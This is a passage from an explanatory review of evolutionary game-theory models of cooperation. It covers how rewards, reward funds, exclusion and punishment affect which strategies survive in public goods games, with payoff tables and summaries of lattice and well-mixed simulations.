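Π_C = r(N_C + N_R + 1)/5 − 1 + βN_R/4

Π_R = Π_C − γ(N_C + N_R)/4

Π_D = r(N_C + N_R)/5

Here β is the most that a player can receive in rewards from one group, and γ is the most that a rewarder can give up by rewarding others in that group. The two can differ. For example, praise takes almost no effort to give and may mean a lot to the recipient, while an expensive present may disappoint.

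Take r = 2, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.05, and place a single defector among rewarders. It belongs to five groups with four contributors each and gets 1.6 from each group, or 8.0 in total. Each neighbouring rewarder shares two groups with the defector, where it earns 1.2375 per group. In its three other groups it earns 1.85 each, which brings its total to 8.025. The same sums for other positions give:

| Position | Payoffs | Who gains |
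|---|---|---|
| One D among R | D 8.0, R 8.025 | Almost even |
| Straight border between D and R | D 2.8, R 4.96 | R |
| One C among R | C 9.5, R 8.8 | C |
| Straight border between C and R | C 6.58, R 7.68 | R |
| One D among C | D 8.0, C 4.2 | D |
| Straight border between D and C | D 2.8, C 2.2 | D |

So rewarders beat defectors, defectors beat plain cooperators, and plain cooperators can spread among rewarders. Szolnoki and Perc ran the game at these values on a small grid that started with separate blocks of the three strategies, and the blocks invaded one another in this order. Larger grids with random starts produced the same patterns.

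Plain cooperators replace rewarders less reliably than they replace pool punishers, whom they out-earn by 5γ in any position. A lone cooperator among rewarders earns 0.5β + 5γ more than its neighbours, but a cooperator on a straight border with rewarders earns 1.5β − 5γ less than the rewarder facing it, because the rewarder has other rewarders behind it who give it bonuses and the cooperator has only cooperators behind it. Plain cooperators therefore spread among rewarders in small patches and do not advance along a straight border.

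### Why a moderate reward can beat a larger one

At r = 2, defectors win if there are no rewards. With a cost of γ = 0.01, Szolnoki and Perc found five phases as the reward rises:

| Reward β | Surviving strategies |
|---|---|
| Low | D |
| A very narrow band | D+R |
| Up to 0.775 | R |
| 0.775 to 0.873 | D+C+R |
| Above 0.873 | C+R |

Everybody contributes when the reward β is slightly below 0.775, but some players defect when it is slightly above. At r = 2, plain cooperators cannot survive against defectors on their own. They can survive only near rewarders, and a larger reward makes those positions more profitable. Once plain cooperators survive there, defectors can return by exploiting them. Similarly, a heavier fine from pool punishers brings defectors back by letting plain cooperators survive.

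The three-rate formula from the first section predicts the direction of this change. In this loop, the defectors' share is proportional to the rate at which plain cooperators invade rewarders. That rate depends on the lone cooperator's lead of 0.5β + 5γ, so a larger reward and a higher cost should both increase the defectors' share. In the simulations, the defectors' share rose more steeply with β when γ was higher. Szolnoki and Perc compare this to a predator that benefits when someone feeds its prey.

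Defectors disappear again above β = 0.873, which the formula does not predict. The bonuses are probably then large enough for rewarders and the cooperators among them to withstand defectors together. A higher cost of rewarding raises this upper threshold considerably. At γ = 0.05, for instance, the cycle still ran at β = 0.9.

Plain cooperators and rewarders then coexist, which they could not do in a well-mixed population. With no defectors left, everyone gets the same from the common pool, so payoffs differ only because of the bonuses. A rewarder gives up γ/4 to give each group member β/4, while a plain cooperator receives these bonuses but gives none. This creates a second cooperation problem, in which plain cooperators play the role of defectors. Rewarders survive it by forming compact clusters, as cooperators do among defectors in the ordinary game.

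The phase with only rewarders may be less secure than it looks. A plain cooperator introduced there would earn more than its neighbours, as it would among pool punishers. It is less clear whether its descendants would persist, because rewarders do better along straight borders.

### More productive public goods

At r = 3.5, defectors still win without rewards. The phases appear in nearly the same order as at r = 2, but all the thresholds move to much lower rewards. The D+R phase expands until the phase with only rewarders disappears.

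A more productive public good (a higher r) expands the region in which defectors persist through the cycle, although one might expect the opposite. At γ = 0.05, the defectors' share within the cycle climbs to about 0.19, well above its peak in the run at r = 2 and γ = 0.01. Szolnoki and Perc argue that a higher r supports plain cooperators, whose greater numbers give defectors more chances to win back ground from rewarders. In the three-rate formula, a higher r also slows the defectors' invasion of cooperators, and rewarders lose share as a result. The contest between cooperators and rewarders does not depend on r, because both draw equally on the pool.

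At r = 4.4, cooperators and defectors coexist without reward or punishment, so there is no phase with only defectors. A larger reward now always lowers the defectors' share, although at γ = 0.01 they die out only above β = 0.58. The three-strategy phase covers a much smaller part of the diagram.

At this r, small rewards mainly determine which kind of cooperator survives alongside the defectors. At γ = 0.001, plain cooperators survived at β = 0.003 and rewarders at β = 0.004. In both runs, the defectors' share soon settled at a level that depended only on r, and then one kind of cooperator slowly replaced the other. Szolnoki and Perc attribute this to indirect territorial competition, as with peer punishers.

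That explanation must be incomplete. A rewarder surrounded only by defectors and other rewarders receives β for each cost γ it bears, so it does at least as well as a plain cooperator in the same place whenever β exceeds γ. If rewarders and plain cooperators never met, rewarders should already win at β = 0.003, which is three times the cost. Plain cooperators probably won there because they also touch rewarders and collect their bonuses. On a straight border between the two strategies, payoffs are equal at β = 10γ/3, or 0.0033, which lies between the two simulated values.

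As the reward rises further at r = 4.4, plain cooperators return and gradually increase relative to rewarders. Once the defectors have died out, this trend reverses.

### Rewards in a well-mixed population

The loop described so far depends on the lattice. With the payoffs above, a rewarder in a well-mixed population earns γ(1 − d) less than a plain cooperator, where d is the share of defectors. The ratio of rewarders to cooperators can therefore only fall, as the ratio of hedgers to cooperators does. *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation* similarly finds that, in well-mixed models in general, incentives cannot maintain cooperation unless there are also incentives to reward, because rewarding is itself a kind of prisoner's dilemma.

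A reward fund works differently. Sasaki and Unemi (2011), in *Replicator dynamics in public goods games with reward funds*, found a rock-paper-scissors cycle in an infinite well-mixed population in which everybody had to take part. Their rewarders pay into a fund that benefits all contributors to the public good. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games*, extended the model. In their version, contributing to the public good costs c and paying into the fund costs c'. The fund multiplies its income by r' and divides it equally among the m contributors in the group, i of whom are rewarders:

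Π_D = B(m)

Π_C = B(m) − c + c'r'i/m

Π_R = B(m) − c + c'r'i/m − c'

Suppose that B(m), the benefit everybody receives from the public good, is constant, so that it can be left out when comparing payoffs. If c is added to each payoff and the result divided by c', a defector gets c/c', a plain cooperator gets r'i/m and a rewarder gets r'i/m − 1. These are the payoffs of the optional public goods game. Defectors stay out of the fund for a fixed income, as loners stay out of the game, while plain cooperators free-ride on the fund and rewarders contribute to it. The strategies therefore form the same kind of cycle, in which defectors beat plain cooperators, plain cooperators beat rewarders and rewarders beat defectors. As in the optional game, the cycle arises because a unit paid into the fund returns r'/m to the payer, which is more than 1 when few others share it.

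Sasaki and Uchida used groups of five with c = c' = 0.1 and r' = 2.5. If the benefit is constant, rewarders do better than plain cooperators when more than about 52% of the population defects, and contributors do better than defectors when rewarders make up more than two thirds of contributors. The population then circles around a point with roughly 32% rewarders, 16% plain cooperators and 52% defectors.

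The two games treat a lone participant differently, which affects how the cycle starts. In the original optional game, a cooperator with no partner earns only the loner's income. A lone rewarder spends 0.2 and gets back 0.25 from the fund, so it earns 0.05 more than the defectors around it. A single rewarder can therefore start the fund, whereas a single peer punisher among defectors cannot establish punishment. However, this advantage depends on the assumption that the fund pays out 2.5 times its income even when its only payer is also its only recipient.

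Stock, Valverde and colleagues use "reward" to mean the synergy factor r in *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups in the Optional Public Goods Game* (2024), and nobody in their model pays a bonus. The simulations are still relevant to reward funds because their payoff formula gives a lone cooperator r − 1, as the fund does. In well-mixed groups of five with a loner's income of 1 and noise of 0.1, cooperators, defectors and loners coexisted almost steadily at r = 2.5 and took turns dominating at r = 3.5. With noise of 1, the three runs they show at r = 3.5 cycled until only defectors were left.

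Among 8,192 players, cycles lasted longest in groups of four. In groups of 8 and 16, they appeared at higher values of r but ended sooner. Cooperators won when r was at least the group size. Second-order free-riding on the fund stops being profitable when r' is at least n, because a rewarder then gets its payment back even if all n members share the fund.

### When the reward fund is only temporary

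Sasaki and Uchida focused mainly on a public good that needs a minimum number of contributors. B(m) is 1 if at least k group members contribute and 1 − p if fewer do, where p is the risk of failure. Without rewards, two outcomes are stable for any k above 1 if the risk is high enough. Either nobody contributes or a substantial share of the population does, depending on how many contributed at the start.

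Rewarders remove this dependence on where the population starts. They spread among the defectors and raise the number of contributors, after which plain cooperators replace them. If the risk is low, defectors then return and the population keeps cycling. For k = 3 in groups of five, the shares can settle into a single repeating loop. If the risk is above a critical value, the population settles at a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, or at full cooperation when the good requires everyone to contribute. By then the rewarders have vanished, but contributing is still worthwhile because each contributor may be the one who prevents failure.

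Second-order free-riding does no harm in this case because the fund is no longer needed. This result depends on the public good having a threshold, since without one cooperators need continued support.

Rewards can also help pool punishment become established. Sasaki and colleagues found that the shares of cooperators, defectors and rewarders followed closed orbits in a very large population. If rewarders gave pool punishers an extra bonus, a few punishers could invade this cycling population and eventually take over. Punishers also had to fine plain cooperators to keep them out afterwards. Sasaki and Unemi report that a simple sanction against second-order free-riders can leave a population of only rewarders.

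Rewarding can also become profitable when others know about it. In *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, players first decide whether to contribute and then whom to reward, and their habits of rewarding may become public. A rewarder gains if others contribute more when they play with it. In the simplified games described in Hauert's *Reward & Punishment* (2005), rewards and punishment can both bring about cooperation, but only when players have reputations. Cycles can still occur with reputation. Sasaki and Uchida note that Hauert's 2010 model of rewards and reputation produced similar oscillations.

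### A strategy that punishes and rewards

Some theories of human cooperation hold that the same people punish cheats and reward cooperators. Szolnoki and Perc (2013), in *Correlation of positive and negative reciprocity fails to confer an evolutionary advantage*, tested whether this combination would spread. They placed defectors (D), peer punishers (P), rewarders (R) and players who do both (B) on the lattice, with no plain cooperators. The fine and the reward had the same size β and the same cost γ.

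All three cooperative strategies receive the same payoff from the pool and the same rewards, and each defector loses β/4 for every P and B player in its group. Nobody receives the fines. The strategies differ in what they pay per group:

| Strategy | Cost per group |
|---|---|
| P | γN_D/4 |
| R | γ(N_P + N_R + N_B)/4 |
| B | γ |

A B player pays for every other member of its group, whether that member defects or cooperates, so its cost is as fixed as a pool punisher's fee. (The formulas printed in the paper leave out the contribution of 1 that the text describes, and the sums below include it.)

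Szolnoki and Perc left out plain cooperators to avoid second-order free-riding, but punishers still free-ride in another way, by accepting rewards without giving any. Once the defectors are gone, punishers have nothing deducted from their payoffs, while B players still lose the full γ.

This completes a loop at r = 2.5, a value at which cooperators cannot survive without sanctions. With β = 0.55 and γ = 0.1, the payoffs summed over five groups are:

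| Position | Payoffs | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| One D among P | D 7.25, P 6.45 | D |
| One P among B | P 10.25, B 9.475 | P |
| One D among B | D 7.25, B 8.475 | B |
| One D among R | D 10, R 8.525 | D |

Defectors (D) beat players who only punish (P), P beats players who both punish and reward (B), and B beats D. Punishment or reward alone is too weak to stop a defector here, but the two together are strong enough. In the simulations, islands of P and islands of players who only reward (R) both shrank among defectors, while an island of B grew until it met P. Travelling waves of D, P and B then filled the grid.

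The cycle can end smoothly or abruptly, depending on β and γ. At γ = 0.05, raising β lets punishers cope with defectors on their own, and the share of B falls smoothly to zero. At β = 0.37, raising γ reduces the share of punishers smoothly to zero. At β = 0.55, raising γ makes the three shares swing more widely around their averages, none of which approaches zero, until at γ ≈ 0.124 one strategy dies out and the cycle stops abruptly. B takes over the grid if the punishers die out first, and defectors take over if B dies out first.

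Szolnoki and Perc tested whether the growing swings were caused by a small grid. They multiplied the variance of the defectors' share over time by the number of players, L². The product, χ, was the same on grids of different sizes and grew without limit as γ approached the critical value, so they conclude that the swings are not a finite-size effect.

This is convincing evidence that the cycle cannot continue beyond γ ≈ 0.124, however large the grid. But because χ contains the factor L², an equal χ means that the share itself swings less on a larger grid at any given cost below the critical one. A larger grid can therefore sustain the cycle closer to the critical cost.

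At r = 4.5, where cooperators can survive without sanctions, the cycle does not appear. Over most of the diagram, the population changes from D to D+P and then to P as the fine rises. R and B survive only if their costs are tiny, about a thousandth of β. In that narrow region, raising β alone can produce seven phase changes in a row, and all four strategies coexist in one phase. None of these mixtures depends on cyclic dominance. B can displace R there, and sometimes P, because it does better against the defectors they all compete with.

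Szolnoki and Perc conclude that combining the two sanctions gives no notable advantage, in line with surveys and experiments that found no link between people's readiness to punish and to reward. The conclusion is firmer for r = 4.5 than for r = 2.5, where B survives over quite a wide range. But in much of that range, B survives because of the cycle, in which punishers keep displacing it. The band where B coexists with defectors and no other strategy is very narrow.

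### Reward or punishment?

Fines and bonuses can be compared directly on the lattice, since both change the gap between a sanctioner's payoff and that of the defector next to it. For the peer versions, with the same β and γ, they add the following to the sanctioner's side:

| Position | Punishment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lone defector among sanctioners | 5β − 0.5γ | 4.5β − 4.5γ |
| Straight border with defectors | 1.75β − 1.75γ | 3.25β − 3.25γ |
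| Lone sanctioner among defectors | 0.5β − 5γ | 0 |

Rewards are almost twice as effective as punishment on a straight border, because a rewarder there has more rewarders than defectors in its groups. A lone rewarder among defectors also loses nothing by its strategy because it has nobody to reward, while a lone punisher loses payoff for every defector it meets. Punishment works better against isolated defectors, and defection usually enters a cooperative area through them.

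The main weakness of rewards appears after the defectors have gone. Punishers then earn as much as plain cooperators, but a lone plain cooperator among rewarders earns 0.5β + 5γ more than the rewarders do. For this reason, Szolnoki and Perc judge costly rewards less efficient overall than costly punishment. They add that rewards need a much higher benefit-to-cost ratio. In the extreme case β = γ, every entry for reward in the table is zero, whereas peer punishers can eliminate plain cooperators even when the fine equals the cost.

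The case for rewards is stronger when the measure is players' earnings instead of the number who contribute. A fine lowers the payoff of both the punisher and the punished player, while a reward raises total payoff if β is greater than γ. In a population of only rewarders, each player earns 5(r − 1) + 5(β − γ) from its five groups. At r = 2, β = 0.7 and γ = 0.01, that is 8.45, compared with 5 in a population of punishers. This advantage comes entirely from the assumption that a bonus is worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver.

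Changing who receives the reward can also reverse the ranking. In one version of the four-strategy model, rewarders rewarded only other players who also rewarded. This stopped punishers from collecting rewards without giving any, which had held rewarders back. Rewards then completely outperformed punishment at low cost and high β, and punishment won only when γ was relatively high. The combined strategy still gained little, since it survived only where rewarders (R) did too.

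*First carrot, then stick* models an institution that switches from rewards to punishment. Switching makes good use of a fixed budget, because the whole budget can fund a bonus for a group's only contributor or a fine for its only defector. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* shows that optional participation helps institutional punishment get started over a much broader range of parameters than compulsory participation does.

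Laboratory results are mixed. In *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, small fines raised cooperation significantly, while rewards alone did little. But in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) argue that typical experiments favour punishment because they suppress the future consequences of participants' choices.

### Rewards and fines when a resource can run out

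In the models above, the public good is equally productive however people have behaved in the past. Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, let behaviour change the state of a shared resource, such as a fishery. Players meet in pairs many times. Each cooperates with probability p if its partner cooperated in the last round, and with probability q if its partner defected. The state of the resource, n, runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full) and changes as

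dn/dt = n(1 − n)(p + q − 1)

Cooperating costs c and gives the partner a benefit, which is larger when the resource is full. An outside institution rewards anyone who cooperates with a defector and fines anyone who defects against a cooperator. The sizes of the reward and fine depend on the state of the resource.

Mandal and colleagues found that the reward in the depleted state must exceed c to protect the resource from complete depletion whatever strategy the population starts with. Below that level, a cooperator facing a defector gets less than a defector facing another defector, so general defection can sustain itself. A large enough reward prevents complete depletion without any fine. For example, a reward above 3 is sufficient when the benefit in the depleted state is 2 and c = 1.

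Fines matter more than rewards for how far the resource recovers. In Mandal and colleagues' numerical results, a fine equal to c in the full state led to complete recovery for every permitted reward. They therefore suggest that institutional rewards alone may not be enough. This is compatible with the first result, because a resource can escape complete depletion and still settle at a partial level or keep fluctuating.

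Rewards can also start or stop an oscillation. In one example, c was 1, the benefits were 2 and 2.2, the fine in the depleted state was 1.6, and the reward and fine in the full state were both 0.5. The population reached a steady state when the reward in the depleted state was above 1.6. With that reward at 1.5, the resource and the players' probabilities of cooperating rose and fell together, and two different starting points led to the same repeating cycle.

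As with adaptive punishment, the whole population uses one strategy at any moment, and small mutations shift that strategy gradually up and down, so this oscillation is not a cycle among strategies. The loop of defectors, plain cooperators and rewarders also cannot form, because the institution pays for the rewards and there are therefore no second-order free-riders to replace the rewarders.

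## How does excluding defectors change which strategies survive?

An excluder (E) contributes to the common pool and also pays to shut defectors out of it, so the defectors get nothing and the contributors divide the whole pool among themselves. The excluder recovers part of its cost this way, which a punisher does not.

Exclusion, like punishment, can be peer or pool. A peer excluder incurs a cost ε for each defector in its group, while a pool excluder incurs a fixed cost δ in advance, whether or not anyone defects. In the basic versions of both models, one excluder is enough to exclude every defector in the group.

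### A single excluder among defectors

Sasaki and Uchida (2012), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, worked out peer exclusion for an infinite well-mixed population. If c, d and e are the shares of cooperators, defectors and excluders, and G is the group size, the average payoffs are

Π_E = r − 1 − ε(G − 1)d

Π_C = r − 1 − (1 − e)^(G−2) · r(G − 1)d/G

Π_D = (1 − e)^(G−2) · r(G − 1)c/G

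The factor (1 − e)^(G−2) shrinks as excluders become more common, because fewer groups are then without one.

In groups of five with r = 3, a single excluder among defectors contributes 1, which grows to 3, and keeps all of it because the defectors are shut out. Excluding each defector costs ε, so the excluder earns 2 − 4ε after subtracting its contribution. The defectors earn 0, so a single excluder can spread whenever ε is below 0.5, or below (r − 1)/(G − 1) for groups of size G. A lone peer punisher among defectors would lose 0.4 on its contribution and also pay for four fines. If ε is above 0.5, the outcome depends on the starting shares. At ε = 1, excluders take over only if they start with more than half the population.

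Loners help cooperators for a similar reason, but excluders reduce the number of sharers by shutting defectors out. When Sasaki and Uchida let each excluder shut out only one defector, with r = 3, a lone excluder shared with the other three and got back 0.75 for its contribution of 1. It must shut out at least three of the four to gain. Exclusion is also harder to start in larger groups, because the limit on ε falls from 0.5 in groups of five to 0.22 in groups of ten.

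Exclusion does not have to be reliable to work, at least once excluders are common. A lone defector among excluders faces four attempts to shut it out, one from each excluder, and defectors are certain to win only if each attempt succeeds less than about 4.5% of the time.

### Why plain cooperators do not undo peer exclusion

Averaged over all groups, excluders can earn more than plain cooperators, even though plain cooperators earn more in any group that contains both. This is another case of Simpson's paradox. Plain cooperators free-ride on excluders just as they do on punishers, which is known as second-order free-riding. But an excluder always has at least one excluder in its group, itself, while a plain cooperator often has none and must then share with defectors.

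Whether excluders or plain cooperators earn more depends on how common excluders already are. At ε = 0.1, when some defectors are present, excluders earn more while they make up less than 45% of the population. Above 45%, plain cooperators earn more because somebody else usually does the excluding. Each time a few defectors appear and die out, the excluders' share moves towards 45%. That is far above the 4.5% needed for cooperating to earn more than defecting. In a well-mixed population of peer punishers, by contrast, each such episode reduces the punishers' share until defectors can take over.

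An excluder gains most in groups where nobody else would have excluded the defectors. Protective cooperators in the collective-risk game have a similar advantage when they complete a quorum. Li and colleagues deliberately ruled out a quorum of one in that game, because a single newcomer could then trigger the protection. With exclusion, one excluder is enough, and defectors do not benefit as they do from the protection.

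No cycle forms in this model. Once the defectors are gone, excluders pay nothing extra and earn as much as plain cooperators.

### A standing cost brings back the cycle

The result assumes that spotting a defector is free. Sasaki and Uchida note that if monitoring has a cost, plain cooperators beat excluders and full cooperation is no longer stable. *Evolutionary dynamics in the public goods games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) adds a monitoring cost of 0.1, which excluders pay even when there is nobody to exclude. With r = 3 and ε = 0.4, excluders beat defectors, defectors beat plain cooperators, and plain cooperators beat excluders.

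By the test from the first section, the swings keep widening, because the growth rates of rare strategies multiply to 0.012, which is less than the product of the decline rates, 0.076. Liu and colleagues agree that the cycle through the three uniform states attracts the population, but they also report a stable limit cycle inside it. Their equations rule out this limit cycle because, after a suitable change in the speed at which the population moves along its path, every patch of starting points grows in area as it moves, whereas the area inside a repeating loop would have to stay the same.

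Pool exclusion produces closed loops. With a fee of 0.4 and monitoring at 0.1, a pool excluder earns 1.5 in every group, whatever the others do. It therefore acts like a loner with σ = 1.5, except that it also protects the cooperators in its group. Players who do not exclude earn (r − 1)f on average, where f is the share of cooperators among them, exactly as participants do in the optional game. The population circles around a point with about 72% cooperators, 24% defectors and 4.5% excluders, and the size of the loop depends on where the population started. Players earn an average of 1.5 each over a loop, compared with 2 under full cooperation.

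The cycle of defectors, cooperators and excluders also appears in Xiaofeng Wang's model of global exclusion, which works between groups, the American Institute of Physics reported. In that model, cooperation can establish itself even when it is rare at first.

### Excluding defectors partway through a repeated game

In a single-round game, exclusion takes effect before the defector has gained anything, but in real groups people usually need to see somebody free-ride first. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) models this delay. After each round, the group plays again with probability w, so the game lasts R = 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Excluders pay a monitoring cost m for the whole game and shut out all defectors from round s onwards, at a one-off cost of ε per defector. Until then, defectors share the pool as usual.

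A cycle of cooperators, defectors and excluders forms if

s < 1 + G[(r − 1)R − m − (G − 1)ε] / [(G − 1)r]

A lone excluder can spread among defectors only if it excludes them early enough. With G = 5, r = 3, R = 10, m = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, it loses 0.4 in each round before the exclusion and earns 2 in each round from then on. Monitoring and excluding the four defectors takes away another 1.7 in total. The excluder ends up 1.5 ahead of the defectors if it excludes them in round 8, but 0.9 behind if it waits until round 9. The break-even point is about 8.6.

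Exclusion therefore does not have to happen early in these settings, since it still works with fewer than three of ten rounds left. The limit is much stricter in short games. If the game lasts two rounds on average and the other values stay the same, excluders must act in the first round.

Beyond the limit, everybody ends up defecting. In a narrow range just above it, excluders could still hold off defectors if they were already common, but plain cooperators, who avoid the monitoring cost, gradually reduce the number of excluders. Within the cycle, plain cooperators are the most common strategy on average. Their share is highest when exclusion happens in the first round and falls the later it happens.

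Liu and colleagues again describe the oscillation as a limit cycle, but the same area argument rules that out when there are no mutations. With exclusion in the first round, the product of the decline rates is only about 9% larger than the product of the growth rates, so the swings widen slowly and a path followed for a limited time looks almost closed. Rare mutations can keep the population away from the extremes and sustain a regular oscillation, while mutations above a critical rate led to a steady mixture. With early exclusion, simulated populations of 100 players with a mutation rate of 1% spent most of their time in states dominated by plain cooperators.

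In *Indirect exclusion can promote cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022), an organizer identifies defectors with some probability. Cooperation stays high if that probability is high, and a higher average number of rounds also promotes cooperation.

### Fining a few defectors and excluding many

Exclusion can also depend on how many players defect. An environmental agency, for example, may fine polluting firms when there are few but close them down when there are many. Liu, Wang and colleagues modelled players who fine defectors when there are few in the group and exclude them when the number passes a threshold. The fine and the cost of each sanction were set at 0.4, and these players also paid the monitoring cost of 0.1.

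Players who only fined lost to defectors, and players who only excluded took part in the cycles described above. With an intermediate threshold for switching from fines to exclusion, the oscillation disappeared, and cooperators, defectors and switching players settled into a steady mixture. This happened with both peer and pool sanctions, and a lower threshold led to more cooperation. Defectors probably earn enough to persist while they are few and only fined, but lose everything once they are numerous and excluded.

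The exact position of each threshold should be treated with some caution because, in the published payoffs, players count only the defectors among the other group members. A defector therefore counts one fewer defector than a contributor in the same group does. When the number of defectors equals the threshold, the contributors divide the whole pool as if the defectors had gone, while the defectors still receive their shares and pay fines. With the threshold at one, this affects every group that has a single defector and at least one switching player.

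*The evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods game* applies a similar rule on a network, where peer excluders act only if the number of defectors exceeds a tolerance level. Cooperation then emerges at much lower values of r.

### Exclusion against punishment

Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2017), in *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations*, put both sanctions into one finite well-mixed population. They used the optional game, so loners were also present, with mutations as rare as in the earlier finite-population models of that game. Their formulas for strong imitation give these shares of time for 100 players:

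| Contest | Time spent by each sanctioner | Other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Pool excluders against pool punishers | 25% against 6% | C 38%, D 19%, L 13% |
| Peer excluders against peer punishers | 59% against 39% | about 2% in all |
| Peer excluders against pool excluders | 97% against less than 1% | about 2% in all |

Excluders beat punishers who fund their sanctions in the same way, presumably because a single excluder can spread among defectors and a single punisher cannot. Whether sanctioners pay a standing fee matters even more. When excluders and punishers both pay one, plain cooperators replace them and the population keeps moving through the other strategies. Peer sanctioners, who pay no standing fee, can dominate the population for a long time. Liu and colleagues report that Li, Cong, Wu and Wang found in 2015 that peer excluders can displace pool excluders if the costs of exclusion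 are small.

The ranking reverses if sanctioners also act against second-order free-riders, the players who do not help pay for sanctioning. Pool excluders then exclude everyone who has not paid the fee, and they take over the population completely, even when they compete with all the other sanctioners at once. Peer exclusion of second-order free-riders looks less promising, because in Sasaki and Uchida's preliminary simulations, ordinary excluders and plain cooperators often undermined the players who used it.

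### Excluders on the lattice need a large enough cluster

Szolnoki and Chen (2017), in *Alliance formation with exclusion in the spatial public goods game*, placed cooperators, defectors, peer punishers and peer excluders on the square lattice, with groups of five and K = 0.5. In a group without excluders, the payoffs are those of the peer punishment model. If the group contains at least one excluder, they become

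Π_C = r − 1

Π_P = r − 1 − γN_D/4

Π_E = r − 1 − εN_D/4

Π_D = −βN_P/4

Here ε is an excluder's maximum cost in one group, reached when all four other members defect, so the cost per defector is ε/4.

With only excluders and defectors on the lattice, the defectors always earn 0 wherever they touch excluders. At r = 3.8, an excluder earns 14 from its five groups before the cost of excluding, and that cost depends on its position:

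| Position of the excluder | Total cost | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| Alone among defectors | 5ε | ε = 2.8 |
| At the corner of a square block | 3ε | ε = 4.7 |
| On a straight border | 1.75ε | ε = 8 |

Excluders on the strongly curved edge of a small island face more defectors than those on the nearly straight edge of a large one. For a given cost, an island therefore grows only if it is larger than a critical size. Szolnoki and Chen confirmed this by placing circular islands of excluders among defectors. The highest cost at which an island could grow increased with its radius and approached 6.749 for a straight border. This limit is below the value of 8 in the table, probably because random copying roughens the border.

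The critical size makes the result depend on the size of the grid. At ε ≈ 6.15, about half the runs on a grid of 60 by 60 players ended with only excluders, and the others ended with only defectors. At the same cost, excluders always won on grids more than 200 players wide. A small grid leaves too little room for a large island to form by chance early on. When each strategy started in patches, excluders also always won on smaller grids.

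Cooperators who exclude defectors do not always need a large cluster to spread. In Wang and Perc's study of expulsion in pairwise games, two adjacent cooperators who expel were enough to take over a lattice of defectors who also expel, provided that the cost of cooperation was not too high.

### How weaker partners make exclusion stronger

Szolnoki and Chen then let all four strategies compete at r = 3.8, with a fine of β = 0.2 and a high punishment cost of γ = 0.6. Punishers died out, but defectors disappeared at every exclusion cost up to ε = 9.442, far above the limit of 6.749 for excluders alone. At the higher limit, an excluder may have to give up more than nine times its contribution of 1 in a single group. Excluders can withstand this higher cost because of plain cooperators, who in most models weaken sanctioners by free-riding on them.

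The reason is that the strategy which fights the defectors need not be the one that pays. Suppose that a row of plain cooperators faces the defectors, with excluders in the rows behind. At ε = 9.442, the payoffs on the two sides are:

| Player | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperator in the front row, excluders behind | 10.96 |
| Defector facing it | 2.28 |
| Excluder in the second row | 11.64 |
| Excluder in the front row, excluders behind | −2.52 |
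| Defector facing that excluder | 0 |

An excluder in the front row would lose to the defector. One row back, it shares only one group with a defector, so its payoff falls by 0.25ε instead of 1.75ε. It still protects four of the front cooperator's five groups, which lets the cooperator easily beat the defector. But the excluder earns slightly more than the cooperator in front and sometimes replaces it, after which the defector can replace the excluder. The mixture of cooperators and excluders beats defectors as long as protected cooperators replace defectors more often than defectors replace exposed excluders. This cannot happen in a well-mixed population, which has no second row.

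Punishers can also help excluders eliminate defectors. When the cost of punishing is low (γ = 0.01, with r and β unchanged), a mixture of the two did so at exclusion costs almost twice 6.749, the limit for excluders alone.

The alliance of punishers and excluders matters more at r = 2, where plain cooperators cannot survive among defectors. Szolnoki and Chen used β = 0.6, γ = 0.01 and ε = 2.4 on a 100 by 100 grid. Defectors won within about 100 steps against cooperators and punishers, and also against cooperators and excluders. When punishers and excluders were both present, the plain cooperators still died out, but the punishers and excluders eliminated the defectors after about 4,000 steps.

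Defectors can spread from inside a patch of punishers, because a lone defector there earns 5 while its neighbours earn about 4.2. They cannot do this in a patch of excluders, where a lone defector earns 0 and its neighbours earn 3.8. But an excluder at a corner among defectors earns −2.2, so patches of excluders shrink from the edge. When the two strategies are mixed, punishers hold the edge and excluders protect the interior. At one point in the simulation, defectors got into a large patch of punishers and spread through it until they reached an area where excluders were mixed in.

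From a random start, the alliance must first survive a period when defectors nearly take over. On a 6,000 by 6,000 grid with ε = 2.56, only a few punishers and excluders remained before an island of both formed and spread. The same thing happened much faster on a random network of a million players, at r = 1.44 and a lower exclusion cost of 0.97.

### Coexistence and drift

Above ε = 9.442, when punishment is still expensive, defectors, cooperators and excluders coexist over a range of costs. The share of defectors rises with ε until the excluders die out, which leaves cooperators and defectors as in the game without sanctions. Szolnoki and Chen describe the three strategies as cyclically dominating, and they needed grids at least 1,200 players wide to keep any of the three from dying out by chance. They did not report invasion rates, and the relation looks looser than rock-paper-scissors.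 At these costs, excluders lose to defectors in direct contact, and cooperators gain ground from defectors mainly when excluders are behind them. Whether a cooperator or an excluder earns more depends on how close the defectors are. In the cycle with pool excluders, by contrast, plain cooperators have the same advantage over excluders everywhere.

Below the threshold, the defectors die out. The remaining strategies then replace one another at random, as plain cooperators and peer punishers do in the punishment model, so the excluders may also drift to extinction. If they do, a new defector among plain cooperators would spread unopposed at r = 2, but none can appear because the model has no mutations.

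## What happens when defectors use the same sanctions against cooperators?

In the models so far, only cooperators could impose sanctions, except for one type of defector that fined other defectors. In experiments, however, people who contribute little sometimes pay to punish those who contribute more. If defectors can also fine cooperators, reward one another or shut cooperators out, sanctions do not necessarily favour cooperation, because they help whichever side uses them more.

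### When anyone can punish anyone

Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, applied this objection to the optional game, in which punishers had interrupted the loners' cycle for long periods. Their players could cooperate, defect or stay out, and could separately decide whether to punish cooperators, defectors and loners. This gives 24 strategies, which competed in a finite well-mixed population with rare mutations. The average over 100,000 random sets of parameters was:

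| Who may punish | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 34% |
| Only cooperators, who may punish only defectors | 87% |
| Everybody, and they may punish anybody | 34% |

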